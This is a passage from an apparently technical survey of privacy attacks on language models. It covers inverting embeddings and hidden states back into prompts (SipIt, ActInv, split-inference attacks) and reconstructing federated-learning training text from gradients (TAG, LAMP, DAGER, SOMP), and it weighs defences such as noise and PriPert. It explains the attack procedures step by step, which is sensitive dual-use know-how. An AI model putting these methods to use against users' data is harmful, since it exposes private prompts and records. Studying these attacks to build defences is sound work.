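Jha and colleagues trained each pair of translators on a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts. They then compared each translated test vector with 8,192 real vectors in the target space to find the closest. Across the 14 pairings of models with different underlying architectures, the closest vector belonged to the right text 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, the figure was zero. The other six pairings were between models based on BERT, whose vectors could be matched almost perfectly without translation.

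Translation was much less reliable on unfamiliar material. Accuracy when translating between the models Granite and GTR fell from 99% on familiar text to 60% on medical records, and accuracy between GTR and E5 fell from 84% to 1%.

After translating a vector correctly, an attacker must still convert it to text. The researchers used a separate inversion method to do this with translated embeddings of company emails, then asked GPT-4o whether the results revealed anything in the originals. An attacker could pass that test by recovering only an email's topic, which is far easier than recovering its wording.

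### Why different prompts give different hidden states

Several operations inside a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for example, can give the same result for a vector and its double, so it might seem that two different prompts could produce the same hidden state.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chat models. The initial parameters θ must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number T of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, any two different prompts s and s′ within the length limit then satisfy

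$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

where r is the final hidden state at the last token. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if a model had a single parameter θ and two prompts gave the states θ and θ², the states would be equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1, and a value drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either one.

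For real transformers, the researchers rule out the "zero everywhere" case by constructing parameters that separate the two prompts. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so all the exceptions together still have zero volume. They also show that gradient steps cannot map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains why text can be recovered even though the model loses information about its input. If any vectors could serve as input, many different inputs would give the same output. But real prompts consist of tokens, so there are far fewer possible inputs.

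### Reading a prompt back token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm called SipIt. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can recover the prompt one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". The attacker runs each of the three tokens through the model and finds that only "a" reproduces the first hidden state. The attacker then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" reproduces the second.

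SipIt needs at most T × |V| trials to recover a prompt of T tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size, compared with up to |V|^T for trying every possible prompt. It also uses gradients to set the order in which it tries tokens. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

The attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position in a known layer. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient way to search for the prompt using only that vector.

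### Rounding, noise and unknown weights

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round. A final state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can encode at most about 3,900 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so some longer prompts must share a final state. Nearly all of these prompts would be gibberish, and collisions between real texts could still be extremely rare.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared the final states of 100,000 prompts in pairs, about 5 billion comparisons per model. They counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. The two closest prompts in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits did not cause collisions either, and SipIt still recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from models with 4-bit weights.

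The theorem gives no minimum distance between two states, which matters if someone adds noise. SipIt is guaranteed to work if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states, but it can still work with larger errors. When Fan and Wang (2026) added noise of size 0.1 to the hidden states of Qwen3-8B in *What Does the Server See?*, SipIt still recovered about 91% of the tokens in short prompts.

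Not knowing the weights is a greater obstacle. Dong and colleagues trained imitations of models derived from Llama 3 and used them to attack the originals, but token F1 never exceeded 43. They did better by running their own texts through the target model, recording its hidden states and training an inverter to recover the texts from those states. Against the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the inverter recovered exactly 61% of short prompts that resembled its training data. It recovered 13% of prompts in a collection where they averaged 89 tokens, and none in one where they averaged 177.

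A trained inverter can also work from a single hidden state. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) trained T5 to reconstruct a prompt's meaning from one vector of 2,048 numbers, using 2.68 million prompts and hidden states from Llama 3.2 1B. This goal is looser than SipIt's exact recovery.

### Prompts from split inference

In split inference, the server has what SipIt requires, but checking tokens one by one is slow. Dong and colleagues instead start with arbitrary input vectors and adjust them by gradient descent until the first layers produce the observed hidden states. They then replace each input vector with the nearest token embedding. This works well for shallow layers but becomes unstable for deep ones, so for deep layers they build each input vector from about 4,000 fixed basis vectors and adjust only the proportions.

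They tested both versions on Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, using 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. The table shows the shallow-layer version at layer 2 and the deep-layer version from layer 8 onwards. The last row is for the trained inverter from *Language Model Inversion*.

| What the attacker sees | Prompts recovered exactly (%) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 2 | 52.6 | 88 |
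| Hidden states, layer 8 | 48.2 | 83 |
| Hidden states, layer 16 | 31.7 | 69 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 27.4 | 75 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 | 4.0 | 56 |
| Next-token logits | 25.4 | 75 |

Information about the prompt is still present at layer 32, since the last layer's hidden states contain everything the logits do. The result there is poor because the search fails to find that information.

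Long prompts are also vulnerable. Dong and colleagues recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token F1 of 87. On two sets of long medical prompts, average F1 was 97 or 98 with the best settings, though the attack recovered no prompt perfectly. Typical errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". The attack also worked on Llama 3.3 70B, with an F1 of 88, but it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the smaller model.

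Fan and Wang found that a simpler version was enough for shallow layers. Their attack, ActInv, adjusts all the input vectors at once to bring the resulting hidden states closer in direction to the observed ones. With the first five layers on the user's device, at least 98% of the tokens it returned were correct for all six Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. On shortened prompts for Qwen3-8B, it matched SipIt's accuracy in 47 seconds, while SipIt took nearly five minutes.

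Keeping more layers on the device makes the text somewhat harder to recover. With half of each hidden state set to zero, the share of tokens recovered correctly on Qwen3-0.6B fell from 99.8% with two layers on the device to 77.7% with seven. But running more layers locally removes much of the benefit of using a server.

### Protecting stored embeddings

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured the effect on GTR-base with 32-token texts. The retrieval score measures how well the search ranks its top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU is out of 100.

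| Noise per coordinate | Retrieval score | BLEU of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Noise of 0.01 per coordinate ruins the reconstruction and lowers retrieval quality by only 2%, but the useful range is narrow. For a vector of length 1 with 768 coordinates, noise of 0.01 has a total length of about 0.28, while noise of 0.1 has a length of 2.8 and overwhelms the vector.

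Seputis and Langerak found that storing each coordinate in 8 bits also hindered vec2text while preserving retrieval, and they consider it simpler than adding noise. Both defences were tested against attacks trained on unprotected vectors. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who trained on noisy vectors might do better. They also acknowledge that even if a vector no longer reveals the wording, an attacker might still infer something general from it, such as a patient's type of treatment.

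Another option is to transform the vectors with a secret key. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a scheme that multiplies them by a secret scaling factor. If the factor is a single number, the vectors keep their direction, and anyone who knows that they originally had length 1 can undo the change. A secret rotation would be harder to undo, but it would preserve all similarities between passages, and vec2vec uses those similarities to translate from an unknown space. Secret projections that keep search accurate may have the same weakness.

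### Protecting hidden states

Noise is less useful in split inference, because the remaining layers need accurate hidden states to produce a good answer. Dong and colleagues tried several defences on Llama 3 8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. A little noise in the input embeddings pushed accuracy below 40% but hardly affected the inversion. Enough noise to stop the attack reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits barely affected the attack. Noise calibrated for differential privacy failed to protect prompts without badly damaging accuracy.

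Fan and Wang propose PriPert, a defence that zeroes the hidden-state entries chosen to cause the largest errors in the reconstructed input. They used Qwen3-0.6B to compare it with adding random noise and with zeroing the smallest entries. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 4, and each defence scored 3.1 or 3.2 at its weakest setting.

| Defence | Strength | Returned tokens that were correct (%) | Answer quality |
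|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.1 | 94.5 | 2.64 |
| Random noise | 1 | 3.6 | 0.54 |
| Zeroing the smallest entries | 50% of entries | 92.9 | 2.36 |
| Zeroing the smallest entries | 90% of entries | 27.8 | 1.62 |
| PriPert | 50% of entries | 37.3 | 2.92 |
| PriPert | 90% of entries | 3.5 | 2.34 |

PriPert offers the best trade-off here, but on Qwen3-30B, zeroing half the entries lowered the average score for accuracy and completeness from 3.75, at the weakest setting, to 2.73. Even then, ActInv recovered 48% of the tokens correctly. PriPert is also slower, taking about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful graphics card, compared with one second for the other defences.

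The protection may be weaker than these results suggest. ActInv does not entirely ignore the zeroed entries, although Fan and Wang argue that it does because it compares directions. If the true hidden state is (3, 4) and the server receives (3, 0), the cosine between them is 0.6, so the attack would reject the correct answer. An attacker who compared only the nonzero entries would find a perfect match.

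Encryption and trusted hardware avoid this trade-off by hiding the hidden states instead of distorting them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but Dong and colleagues consider it far too slow at present. They recommend confidential virtual machines, which use features of AMD processors and Nvidia's H100 GPU to shield a computation from the machine's owner, though they did not measure the overhead. The protected area would have to contain the whole model. If it held only the first two layers, an attacker who received their output could recover about half of short prompts exactly.

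## Recovering training text from a gradient

In federated learning, the server that receives a client's gradient also knows the model's parameters, and an eavesdropper on the connection may know them too. Either can therefore compute the gradient that any suspected text would have produced. The attacks below assume an honest-but-curious attacker, who follows the training protocol but tries to learn the client's data, and they start from a single client's gradient. The first, in 2019, recovered a few sentences approximately. By 2024, an attacker could recover whole batches word for word, mainly because researchers had replaced a search with linear algebra.

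### Words from the embedding table

The simplest leak needs almost no calculation. In a model with a separate table of input embeddings, only the rows for tokens that occur in the training text have a nonzero gradient. Suppose a client trains on "The cat chases the mouse" and "Let sleeping dogs lie", and each word is one token. From the nine nonzero rows, the attacker can identify the nine words, but not their order or which sentence each came from.

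Some models, including GPT-2, have a second table with one row for each position in the text. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) points out that the nonzero rows of this table's gradient give the length of the longest sentence in the batch. The size of a token's row in the gradient also shows roughly how often the token occurred. According to *Decepticons* (2022), attackers can estimate word frequencies with over 99% accuracy if the output layer has a bias, a trained number that the model adds to each token's logit.

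The leak is less clean in models with tied embeddings, which use a single matrix both as the input table and as the output layer. GPT-2 is one of them. Each row then also receives a gradient from the model's predictions. For the logit of token v, this gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v$$

where p_v is the token's probability and y_v is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. In the three-token example from the first section, the probabilities were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the middle token was correct. The gradients are then 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. Softmax gives every token some probability, so every row of a tied matrix receives a nonzero gradient, whether or not the token occurred.

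The tokens that did occur still stand out because their rows are much larger. In a test on GPT-2 with 13,824 tokens, *Decepticons* separated them from the rest with a cutoff on row size.

A client can block this leak by freezing the embeddings, which means leaving them unchanged during training and sending no gradient for them. Gupta and colleagues measured how this affects perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they trained a pre-trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, freezing raised perplexity only from 11.40 to 11.48. When they trained the model from scratch, it rose from 27 to 119. Freezing therefore does little harm when a client adapts an existing model, but the attacker can still use the gradients of other layers.

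### Searching for a text with the same gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that an attacker could recover whole sentences by gradient matching. The attacker makes up an input, computes its gradient, and changes the input until its gradient matches the observed one:

$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x',\, y'} \left\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x', y') - G \right\rVert^2$$

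Here G is the observed gradient, θ stands for the model's parameters, and x′ and y′ are the made-up input and label. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker fills each position with a random vector in place of a token embedding, and chooses a random label.
2. The attacker computes the gradient that this input and label would produce.
3. The attacker measures its distance from the observed gradient and adjusts the vectors and the label slightly to reduce it.
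4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the attacker replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ = 1, which it multiplies by its input x, and its loss is half the square of the result. The gradient with respect to θ is then x². An attacker who observes a gradient of 9 might first guess that x is 2, which gives a gradient of 4. The attacker then adjusts the guess to bring the gradient closer to 9: 2.4 gives 5.76, 2.7 gives 7.29, and the search eventually reaches 3. An input of −3 also matches, but if the only token embeddings are 1, 3 and 4, the input must be 3.

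Far fewer inputs match the gradient of a real model, because that gradient has millions of entries. But the search must adjust thousands of numbers at once and can get stuck at a poor match. It also takes a lot of computation, because step 3 requires the derivative of a gradient.

Zhu and colleagues tried the attack on a BERT model with random weights, using the task of filling in missing words. They reported results for three sentences from a conference website. In one, the words "annual conference" had appeared by step 20, and the sentence was nearly complete by step 30. This proved that recovery was possible, but three sentences are too few to show how often the attack works. When Gupta and colleagues ran it on GPT-2, it produced gibberish even for a batch of one sentence. It succeeded only when they started the search from a text that differed from the true one by a word or two.

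### Why text is harder than images

Gradient matching works better on images than on text, and *TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons. A pixel has fewer possible values than a token. Someone can recognise a face even if every pixel is slightly wrong, but a slightly wrong token number usually means an unrelated word. And the sensitive part of a text may be a single name or date, which the attacker has to recover exactly.

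Word order is also hard to recover. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, give the example of "weather is nice." and "nice weather is.", which may match the observed gradient almost equally well. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, attribute this to token embeddings influencing the gradient more than the vectors that mark position do. Small adjustments to the reconstructed text are also a poor way to correct the order, because swapping two words requires a large change.

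### Three improvements from 2021 and 2022

Researchers usually score these attacks with ROUGE, which ranges from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the true and recovered texts share. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words, so it falls sharply if the words are right but in the wrong order.

TAG changed the way the attacker measures distance. Squared differences depend mostly on the few largest entries of the gradient, while many of the other entries are close to zero. Deng and colleagues therefore added the sum of absolute differences:

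$$D = \lVert G' - G \rVert_2 + \alpha\, \lVert G' - G \rVert_1$$

G′ is the gradient computed from the made-up text, and the weight α is larger for layers near the input. Across three sets of sentences, TAG recovered 29% of tokens from the smallest BERT-style model and 50% from the largest. Its best reported result was eight of the nine tokens (88.9%) in one example sentence.

LAMP also uses GPT-2 to favor natural text. It alternates between adjusting the vectors and trying rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens or moving a phrase. It keeps a rearrangement if it improves a score that combines the gradient match with the text's probability under GPT-2. On single short sentences with BERT, LAMP raised ROUGE-1 from TAG's 79 to 90, and ROUGE-2 much more, from 10 to 52. Without GPT-2, LAMP's ROUGE-2 was only 27. In one case TAG returned "man seem taller than mary kissed has john mph never",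 and LAMP returned "mary has never kissed a man who is taller than john". LAMP could also recover parts of batches of up to four sentences.

FILM, the attack by Gupta and colleagues, takes the list of words recovered from the embedding table's gradient and uses the model being trained to assemble them into a sentence, without gradient matching. It does this with beam search, which extends several partial sentences one word at a time and keeps the most probable. It then rearranges words and phrases to make the sentence more natural. FILM recovered single sentences almost perfectly, and large parts of a sentence from batches of up to 128 sentences.

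However, FILM failed to recover most sentences in a large batch. With 16 Wikipedia sentences, 100 searches recovered at least a quarter of the wording for about a third of them, and only 7% of the sentences FILM produced were that close to a real one. Fluent results could also be misleading. One original sentence described a man killed in a plane crash on 29 March 1959 on the way to Bangui, but FILM's version had him flying to "Guadalcanal, Puerto Rico" in April 2015. Once it has the word list, FILM doesn't compare its sentences with the observed gradient, so the model can combine words from different sentences into something plausible.

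These attacks also relied on favourable conditions. Feng and colleagues note that earlier experiments had switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training and so changes the gradient in ways the attacker can't see. TAG and LAMP were also tested with trainable embeddings, and the attacker in the LAMP tests knew how long each sentence was. Feng and colleagues' attack, GRAB, estimates the dropout pattern along with the text. It recovered up to 92.9% of the training data under standard test conditions and remained effective with dropout on and the embeddings frozen.

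### Why the gradient contains its inputs

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) still defines gradient inversion as the search for a matching gradient, but also says that recent attacks recover text almost perfectly. *DAGER* (2024), one of the most successful attacks, uses a property of linear layers (which multiply their inputs by a matrix) instead of matching gradients.

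Suppose a batch has b tokens, and the vectors that enter the layer are the rows of a b × h matrix X. If the layer's matrix is M, its output is Y = XM. Let D be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. An attacker who receives the gradient with respect to M doesn't see X or D.

If someone increases the entry of M in row j and column k by a small amount ε, token i's output changes by ε times X_ij in column k. The loss changes by ε times X_ij times D_ik. Adding this up over all tokens gives

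$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M_{jk}} = \sum_{i=1}^{b} X_{ij} D_{ik}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M} = X^{\top} D$$

This is the formula from the first section, transposed because the tokens are now rows. Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the same b input vectors, with weights that come from D and differ from column to column.

The gradient's columns therefore lie in the span of the inputs. If b is less than h and D has rank b, they span the same space as the inputs. An attacker who doesn't know D can then test whether a vector was among the inputs by checking whether it lies in the span of the columns.

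Take two tokens in three dimensions, with input vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Suppose the rows of D are (1, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 2). The gradient is

$$X^{\top} D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

None of the three columns is an input vector. But in each column the third entry is the sum of the first two, so all three lie on the same plane. The attacker can now test candidates from the vocabulary:

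- The vector (1, 0, 1) passes, because 1 + 0 = 1. It equals a third of the first column plus a third of the second.
- The vector (1, 1, 0) fails, because 1 + 1 is not 0. The nearest point on the plane is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), at a distance of about 1.15.

If the example had a third token whose vector lay off the plane, the columns would generally span all of three-dimensional space, and every candidate would pass the test. If both rows of D were (1, 2, 1) with the original two tokens, every column would be a multiple of (1, 1, 2), the sum of the inputs, and the true vectors would fail.

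A wrong vector could lie on the plane by coincidence. *DAGER* proves that this has zero probability for a random vector, since a plane has no volume. The guarantee is weaker in practice because token embeddings are not random and computers round numbers. Text is easier to attack than images here because a model's vocabulary is finite and the attacker can test every token in it, whereas an image patch could correspond to endlessly many vectors.

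### How DAGER finds the tokens

An attention layer multiplies its input vectors by three matrices to produce queries, keys and values. Each multiplication is a linear layer, so the gradient for any one of the matrices reveals the span of the inputs, and DAGER uses the gradient for the query matrix.

At the first attention layer, a token's vector depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. The attacker knows the embedding table and can compute this vector for every candidate. DAGER then does the following:

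1. It uses a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions for the span of the first layer's query gradient, and drops directions with negligible singular values.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, and each position if necessary, it computes the vector z that would enter the layer.
3. It measures how far z lies from the span:

$$d(z) = \lVert z - \mathrm{proj}(z) \rVert$$

4. It keeps the token if this distance is below 0.00001.

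Here proj(z) is the closest point to z in the span. GPT-2 adds position information before the first attention layer, so the attacker gets a separate set of tokens for each position. LLaMA models add it after multiplying by the query weights, so the attacker gets only one set for the whole batch and must work out the positions later.

In one test, GPT-2 received 32 sentences totaling 391 tokens, just over half its hidden dimension of 768. The first-layer check reduced the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. A second check, using the next attention layer, left only the correct 32.

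### How DAGER puts the sentences together

The vectors that enter the second attention layer have already passed through the first, so the vector for "dog" is different after "The" than after "My". The attacker can therefore use the second layer's gradient to test combinations of tokens.

Suppose the batch contains "The dog barked" and "My cat slept". The first-layer check on GPT-2 finds "The" and "My" at the first position, "dog" and "cat" at the second, and "barked" and "slept" at the third. The attacker runs "The dog", "The cat" and "My cat" through the first part of the model and checks the vector for each one's last word against the span of the second layer's gradient. "The dog" and "My cat" pass, but "The cat" fails. The attacker then tries "The dog barked", "The dog slept" and so on, until no sentence can be extended.

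DAGER can recover text from GPT-2 and LLaMA one token at a time because these models use causal attention, in which the vector for each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. Adding "barked" after "dog" doesn't change the vector for "dog", so the attacker can confirm the start of a sentence without knowing the rest. SipIt uses the same property to recover prompts, but it needs the hidden state at every position, while DAGER needs only the span of the hidden states of the whole batch.

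Extending partial sentences one token at a time takes far fewer checks than testing every possible sentence. With 32 sentences of 20 tokens and 32 candidates for each position, there are 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sentences. Extending 32 partial sentences with 32 candidates takes 1,024 checks per position, or about 20,000 in total. Each check also takes little compute, because the attacker runs only the first part of the model and never computes a full gradient.

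Encoder models such as BERT let every token draw on the whole sentence, including the words after it. The second-layer vector for "The" therefore depends on "barked", so the attacker can test only complete sentences. Even 8 sentences of 10 tokens each give 8¹⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

DAGER uses several shortcuts to limit the search. It finds the sentence lengths from the positions of end-of-sentence tokens, starts with the shortest sentences, and removes the tokens of each sentence it recovers. It also keeps only the best few candidates for each position and tries at most 10 million combinations, which is only a tiny fraction of the possibilities for longer sentences or larger batches.

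### Results

The researchers tested DAGER mainly on models being trained to classify sentences. This training reveals less through the gradient than training to predict the next token. The table gives average ROUGE-1 scores out of 100 on film reviews, typically 10 to 27 words long. A dash means the researchers did not run that combination or did not report a score for it.

| Reviews in the batch | LAMP, GPT-2 | DAGER, GPT-2 | DAGER, LLaMA-2 7B | LAMP, BERT | DAGER, BERT |
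|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4 | 100.0 | – | 64.7 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 100.0 | – | 46.4 | 98.1 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 99.3 | – | 35.1 | 66.8 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 100.0 | – | 27.3 | 37.1 |
| 16 | – | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 32 | – | 98.0 | 100.0 | – | – |
| 64 | – | 2.8 | 97.9 | – | – |
| 128 | – | 0.0 | 99.7 | – | – |

DAGER fails suddenly on GPT-2 because the number of tokens in the batch exceeds the model's hidden dimension of 768. If a review has about 20 tokens, 32 reviews have 640 tokens, but 64 have 1,280. LLaMA-2 7B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, so even 128 reviews, with about 2,560 tokens, stay below the limit. With shorter sentences of 4 to 9 words, DAGER still recovered batches of 64 perfectly on GPT-2, and its score fell to 30 only at a batch size of 128.

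ROUGE-2 was nearly as high as ROUGE-1 on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 below the limit, so DAGER recovered the word order too. The exception was one set of sentences that scored 86 to 95 on GPT-2. The researchers attribute this to one-word sentences, which their software gives a ROUGE-2 of zero. The main claim of ROUGE scores above 0.99 therefore holds for models with causal attention and batches below the limit, but not for BERT beyond one or two sentences.

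DAGER's summary also describes it as 20 times faster than earlier attacks at the same batch size. On GPT-2 with batches of eight, LAMP did take 18 to 24 times as long as DAGER, but TAG took only about three times as long. On BERT, DAGER could be slower than both. It needed 195 hours for 100 batches of eight film reviews, while LAMP needed 83 and TAG 11. DAGER is also slow with large batches on large models, taking about five hours for each batch of 128 reviews on LLaMA-2.

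Length alone does not prevent text recovery from causal models. DAGER perfectly recovered 512-token passages from court documents on GPT-2, where LAMP scored 10. It also scored above 99 on a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model with one review per batch. Larger models usually have a larger hidden dimension, so an attacker can recover more text at once.

DAGER's scores on GPT-2 also barely changed once the model had already trained on the task, whereas LAMP had found that TAG's score on BERT fell by about half. Gradient matching relies on a search whose difficulty varies with the model's parameters, while the low-rank property DAGER uses holds for any parameters.

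Clients often take several training steps before sending an update, so the server receives only the total change. DAGER treats this total as one gradient, which works if the vectors that enter each layer hardly change during those steps. With 16 reviews, 10 passes over the data and 4 reviews per step, it scored 95 on GPT-2. At five times the learning rate, the score fell to 84.

### What the attack needs

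DAGER doesn't need the gradient of the embedding table, so freezing the embeddings doesn't stop it. It also doesn't need the labels, the sentence lengths or a model of natural language, so it can recover random strings as well as ordinary prose. It does need the model's parameters and vocabulary, and a loss that depends on every input token, which ensures that D has full rank. In next-token prediction training, the final token of each text is only a target and never enters the model, so the check can't find it, but scores were still above 99.

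The most restrictive condition is that the batch must have fewer tokens than the hidden dimension h. *DAGER* describes this as "almost always satisfied" in practical language models, which seems too strong. For a model with h = 4,096, eight documents of 512 tokens or a single document of 4,096 tokens reach the limit. The condition is realistic for short messages and small batches, but not for clients who train on long reports or medical records.

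Near the limit, the span fills almost the whole space, and wrong candidates lie close to it. At the limit, every token in the vocabulary passes the check. DAGER can discard some of the weakest directions to get a partial result, which raised its score from 0 to 30 on the batch of 128 short sentences. *DAGER* treats exact recovery beyond the limit as unachievable, but Shrikanth and colleagues have since achieved it for many sentences in one family of models. The check also depends on precise gradients, and *TIGER* describes it as brittle when clients add noise or round the numbers they send.

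## Recovering text from gradients averaged over many sentences and users

To protect individuals, federated learning relies partly on averaging gradients over the sentences in a batch and the clients in a round. *SOMP* describes a strong expectation that averaging over large batches will hide individual texts.

Averaging defeats the span check that DAGER uses, because the tokens of all sentences and all clients count towards its limit of h. Four clients with 16 sentences of 16 tokens each together contribute 1,024 tokens, which is too many for a model with h = 768. A single client may also exceed the limit. *Decepticons* cites a keyboard-prediction system in which the average user's update covered 400 sentences of four words, or 1,600 words in total.

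But the span check uses only a small part of the gradient. With h = 768, the gradient of a single query matrix has about 590,000 entries, and an attacker can compare whole sentences with the values of those entries.

### Explaining the average with a few sentences

SOMP treats the averaged gradient G as a weighted sum of the gradients of a few sentences:

$$G \approx \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\, g_i$$

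The attacker computes g_i by running candidate sentence i through the model. The task is to find the small set S of candidates, and their weights α_i, that best reproduce G. SOMP does this in three stages:

1. It ranks the tokens in the vocabulary. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own slice of the query gradient. SOMP favours tokens that fit the slices of several heads consistently, and keeps between 960 and 3,200 of them, depending on the batch size.
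2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens with a beam search, scoring each extension by how well it fits the second layer's gradient and how natural it sounds.
3. It selects sentences greedily. It picks the candidate whose gradient best aligns with G, subtracts its contribution, and looks for the candidate that best aligns with the remainder. After each pick, it recalculates the weights of all the selected sentences.

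Suppose three candidates have gradients A = (4, 0, 2), B = (0, 2, 2) and C = (2, 0, −1), and the observed average is (2, 1, 2). The alignment score is the dot product with the average, divided by the candidate's length. A scores 2.68, B 2.12 and C 0.89, so the attacker picks A. The best weight for A alone is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6A from the average leaves (−0.4, 1, 0.8). B aligns best with this remainder, so the attacker adds B. The best weights for A and B together are 0.5 each, which reproduce the average exactly.

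The researchers tested SOMP on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, with texts of up to 512 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-J-6B. The researchers label these scores ROUGE-L in the main results, but in the appendix they list the same numbers for batches of four and eight as ROUGE-2.

| Texts in the batch | DAGER, long film reviews | SOMP, long film reviews | DAGER, short sentences | SOMP, short sentences |
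|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 96.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 | 87.8 | 94.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 89.7 |

SOMP's advantage is largest on long reviews, where DAGER tends to confuse one text with another. One review in a batch of eight began "I didn't think the French could make a bad movie". DAGER returned the opening of a different review, while SOMP recovered the sentence with some repeated words at the end.

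SOMP did slightly better with 16 long reviews than with eight, probably because the researchers raised the number of partial sentences it keeps from six to 12. In a separate test with eight reviews, the same change raised the score from 66 to 79, so the smaller search had missed text that the gradient still contained. On Qwen3-8B with 16 reviews, scores ranged from 73 in French to 84 in Chinese. The researchers report recovering meaningful text from batches of 128.

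The comparison with DAGER calls for caution. The SOMP researchers used their own version of DAGER, which scored 42.5 on GPT-2 with eight long reviews. Such a batch should contain far more than 768 tokens, and the original DAGER scored close to zero beyond that limit. SOMP also doesn't guarantee that a recovered sentence is correct. When Shrikanth and colleagues rebuilt SOMP from its published description, their version recovered no sentence exactly in any test.

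### One client against the others

SOMP assumes the attacker is the server. Shrikanth and colleagues assume it is a client, which can take the difference between two successive models and remove its own contribution to get the average gradient of the other clients. Their main addition is a test for each proposed sentence. After confirming a sentence, the attacker can subtract its gradient and search the remaining gradient for others.

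The nonzero rows of the input embedding gradient give the attacker a list of the other clients' tokens. To put them in order, the attacker uses the gradient of the output layer. If o_v is the row for token v, then

$$-o_v = \sum_{s\,:\,v \text{ follows } s} \alpha_s\, x_s \;-\; \sum_{s} \alpha_s\, p(v \mid s)\, x_s$$

Here s is the beginning of a client's sentence, x_s is the last hidden state after the model reads it, and α_s is its weight in the average. If a client wrote "The dog barked", the row for "barked" contains the hidden state for "The dog". The attacker can run "The dog" through the model and check whether the resulting hidden state points in a similar direction to that row. The second sum adds a background to every row, so the attacker first removes the directions that the rows share. A beam search combines this comparison with the model's estimate of which words are likely to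 follow.

Most of the resulting sentences are wrong. To test one, the attacker computes gradients for each distinct token with respect to its input embedding and to the output of the model's first block at that token. If the sentence is genuine, both gradients should be present in the average, scaled by the same factor β. For example, if 128 sentences have equal weight, β is 1/128 for every token. A token that also occurs in other sentences may give a different factor, because the average combines the gradients from all its occurrences. The attacker therefore accepts a sentence if at least three of its tokens give the same β and one of them is near the end. Requiring a token near the end keeps the attacker from mistaking the beginning of a sentence for the whole sentence.

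The attacker then subtracts the accepted sentences from the original average R₀:

$$R = R_0 - \sum_{x \in \hat{X}} \beta_x \nabla \mathcal{L}(x)$$

where X̂ is the set of sentences recovered so far. The search starts again on R and stops when a pass finds nothing new.

### Why this attack can pass the token limit

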